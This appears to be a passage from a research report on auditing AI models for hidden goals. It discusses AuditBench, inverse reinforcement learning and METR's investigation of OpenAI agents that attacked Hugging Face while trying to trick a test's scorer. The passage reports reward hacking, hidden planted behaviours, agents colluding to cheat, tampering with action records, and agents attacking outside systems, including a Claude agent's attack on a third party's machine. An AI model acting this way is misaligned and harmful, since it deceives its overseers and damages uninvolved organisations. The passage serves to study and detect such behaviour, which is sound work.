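The same kind of evidence did not help the investigator with another model, which cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The autoencoder had a feature for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Someone who breaks a recovered reward into features would face the same difficulty, because they would still have to form a hypothesis about what the model is doing from the list of features.

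The success rates are generous in that only one of the ten guesses has to be right. An auditor with ten suspicions about a real model would still have to find out which was correct. A correct guess also identifies a behaviour, which may not be a goal. For example, one planted behaviour, becoming much more cheerful as a conversation goes on, could easily be a habit. An investigator could test whether the model that seeks emotional attachment has a goal by responding coldly to its first approach and checking whether it tries a different one.

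### Whether inverse reinforcement learning would help

None of the 13 set-ups in *AuditBench* used IRL, so the results don't show whether IRL would do better than an interview or a sparse autoencoder. *IR³* and *The Alignment Auditor* applied it to tuned language models, but they measured success against reward models that the researchers already had.

The benchmark would suit a blind test of IRL. Anyone can obtain the original Llama model and the 56 tuned ones, so an auditor could calculate any response's exact log-ratio. The auditor would then look for what the high-scoring responses have in common.

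The planted behaviour might not stand out in the log-ratios. A version of Claude wrote the demonstration conversations, and half of the 6,000 that each model learned from were ordinary chats without the behaviour, so the largest log-ratios might reflect a reward for sounding like Claude. Training the model to keep the behaviour secret would add a reward for denying it. The auditor would also need the right prompts. A model that praises Anthropic researchers behaves normally with everyone else, so an auditor who never poses as one would find no reward for the praise.

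Comparing two tuned models that had the same kind of training but different planted behaviours would remove part of this problem, because their shared style and secrecy would largely cancel out. An auditor of a commercial model would rarely have a second model like this to compare it with.

Some indirect evidence suggests that comparing a model with its earlier version is worthwhile. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, Julian Minder and colleagues had a language model examine how fine-tuning changed another model's activations. The examining model identified the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than methods based on prompting did. This evidence is indirect because the comparison used activations, whereas IRL would use output probabilities, and because it identified only a subject area, not a goal.

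### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test, when about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines what the agents were trying to achieve, a goal that nobody had planted. METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two staff members to OpenAI, where they worked with Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research.

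METR concluded that the agents' main goal was to understand how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it, rather than to steal the answers to the test, which would be an obvious motive.

Most of the evidence comes from the agents' written reasoning. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. That was too much for three people to read, so they used other AI agents to analyse it. The other agents tagged every motive expressed by each of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour.

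| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program used in the test | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These tags hardly separate the two leading motives, since at least 86 of the agents must have received both. The conclusion depends more on a second classification, which assigned each agent a primary motive. About 60% of the agents mainly wanted to understand or obtain the scorer, and roughly 30% mainly wanted solutions or records. METR warns that the two were often hard to tell apart, because an agent might want records of other attempts to learn about scoring. METR also had no time to check the classifications carefully.

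The agents' beliefs make METR's conclusion more plausible. Many were confident that their task was impossible to solve in the intended way, so they had little reason to look for a legitimate solution. They had also found an improper way to produce correct answers, but they thought the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained that way. An agent with those beliefs had more use for information about the scorer than for the correct answers.

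As far as METR could establish, the belief about the transcripts was false, because OpenAI's scorer made no such check and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had. An IRL algorithm that assumed the agents knew how the scoring worked would therefore infer the wrong goal. Agents that wanted a high score would have submitted their answers and stopped, so the algorithm would attribute their continued efforts to some other reward, perhaps for breaking into computers. The agents' written reasoning shows that a false belief can explain the same behaviour.

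However, the agents' desire for a high score of their own does not explain everything they did. Some risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. Sometimes the agent thought it had little to lose because it had already lost its chance of passing. One wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero." But agents also shared discoveries when doing so brought them no clear benefit. A researcher told METR that the agents' training had sometimes included collaboration with other agents, so some of the help may have been a trained habit. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training.

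One agent's behaviour also gives weak evidence that access to Hugging Face's systems was only a means to an end. The agent, which coordinated much of the cheating, hoped to find a connection between those systems and the test, and it seemed to lose interest after other agents found none. But its transcript ended soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget instead.

How far this evidence can be trusted depends on whether the agents' written reasoning reflects their actual reasons. In the four-in-a-row tournament, language models wrote deep plans that had little effect on their moves. In this case, there are some reasons to trust the text. Many agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. They tried to tamper with the record of their actions but showed no sign of trying to disguise their reasoning. OpenAI also tries to avoid training on written reasoning, which reduces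 the pressure on a model to make that reasoning look good.

The analysis of that text is less reliable. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and could not rule out that it had misled the investigators. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary with the same title, also gives learning about the scorer as the most common reason. Greenblatt was one of the three investigators, so this is not independent confirmation.

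Researchers could separate the motives more cleanly by running agents in a sealed copy of the test, giving some a full description of the scorer and others a set of solutions, and checking which group still looked for a way out. METR had no access to the unreleased research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident, but researchers could still try the experiment on GPT-5.6 Sol.

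Anthropic was able to question a model after a similar incident. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked another organisation's machine during a security exercise in January 2026. To interpret the attack, Anthropic had to work out whether the model knew the machine belonged to an outsider.

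The model considered that the machine might belong to an unrelated third party in 1% of its blocks of reasoning, nearly all at one point in the run. When Anthropic questioned it later, it described the machine as a purpose-built target in 79% of its answers. In the other 21%, it accepted that the machine was real but thought the exercise included it. It never said that the owner was probably an unrelated third party, so the interviews alone would have suggested that the idea had never come up. According to SC Media, the model had also tried eight times to abandon the exercise before the attack, which is hard to reconcile with a goal of breaking into other people's machines.
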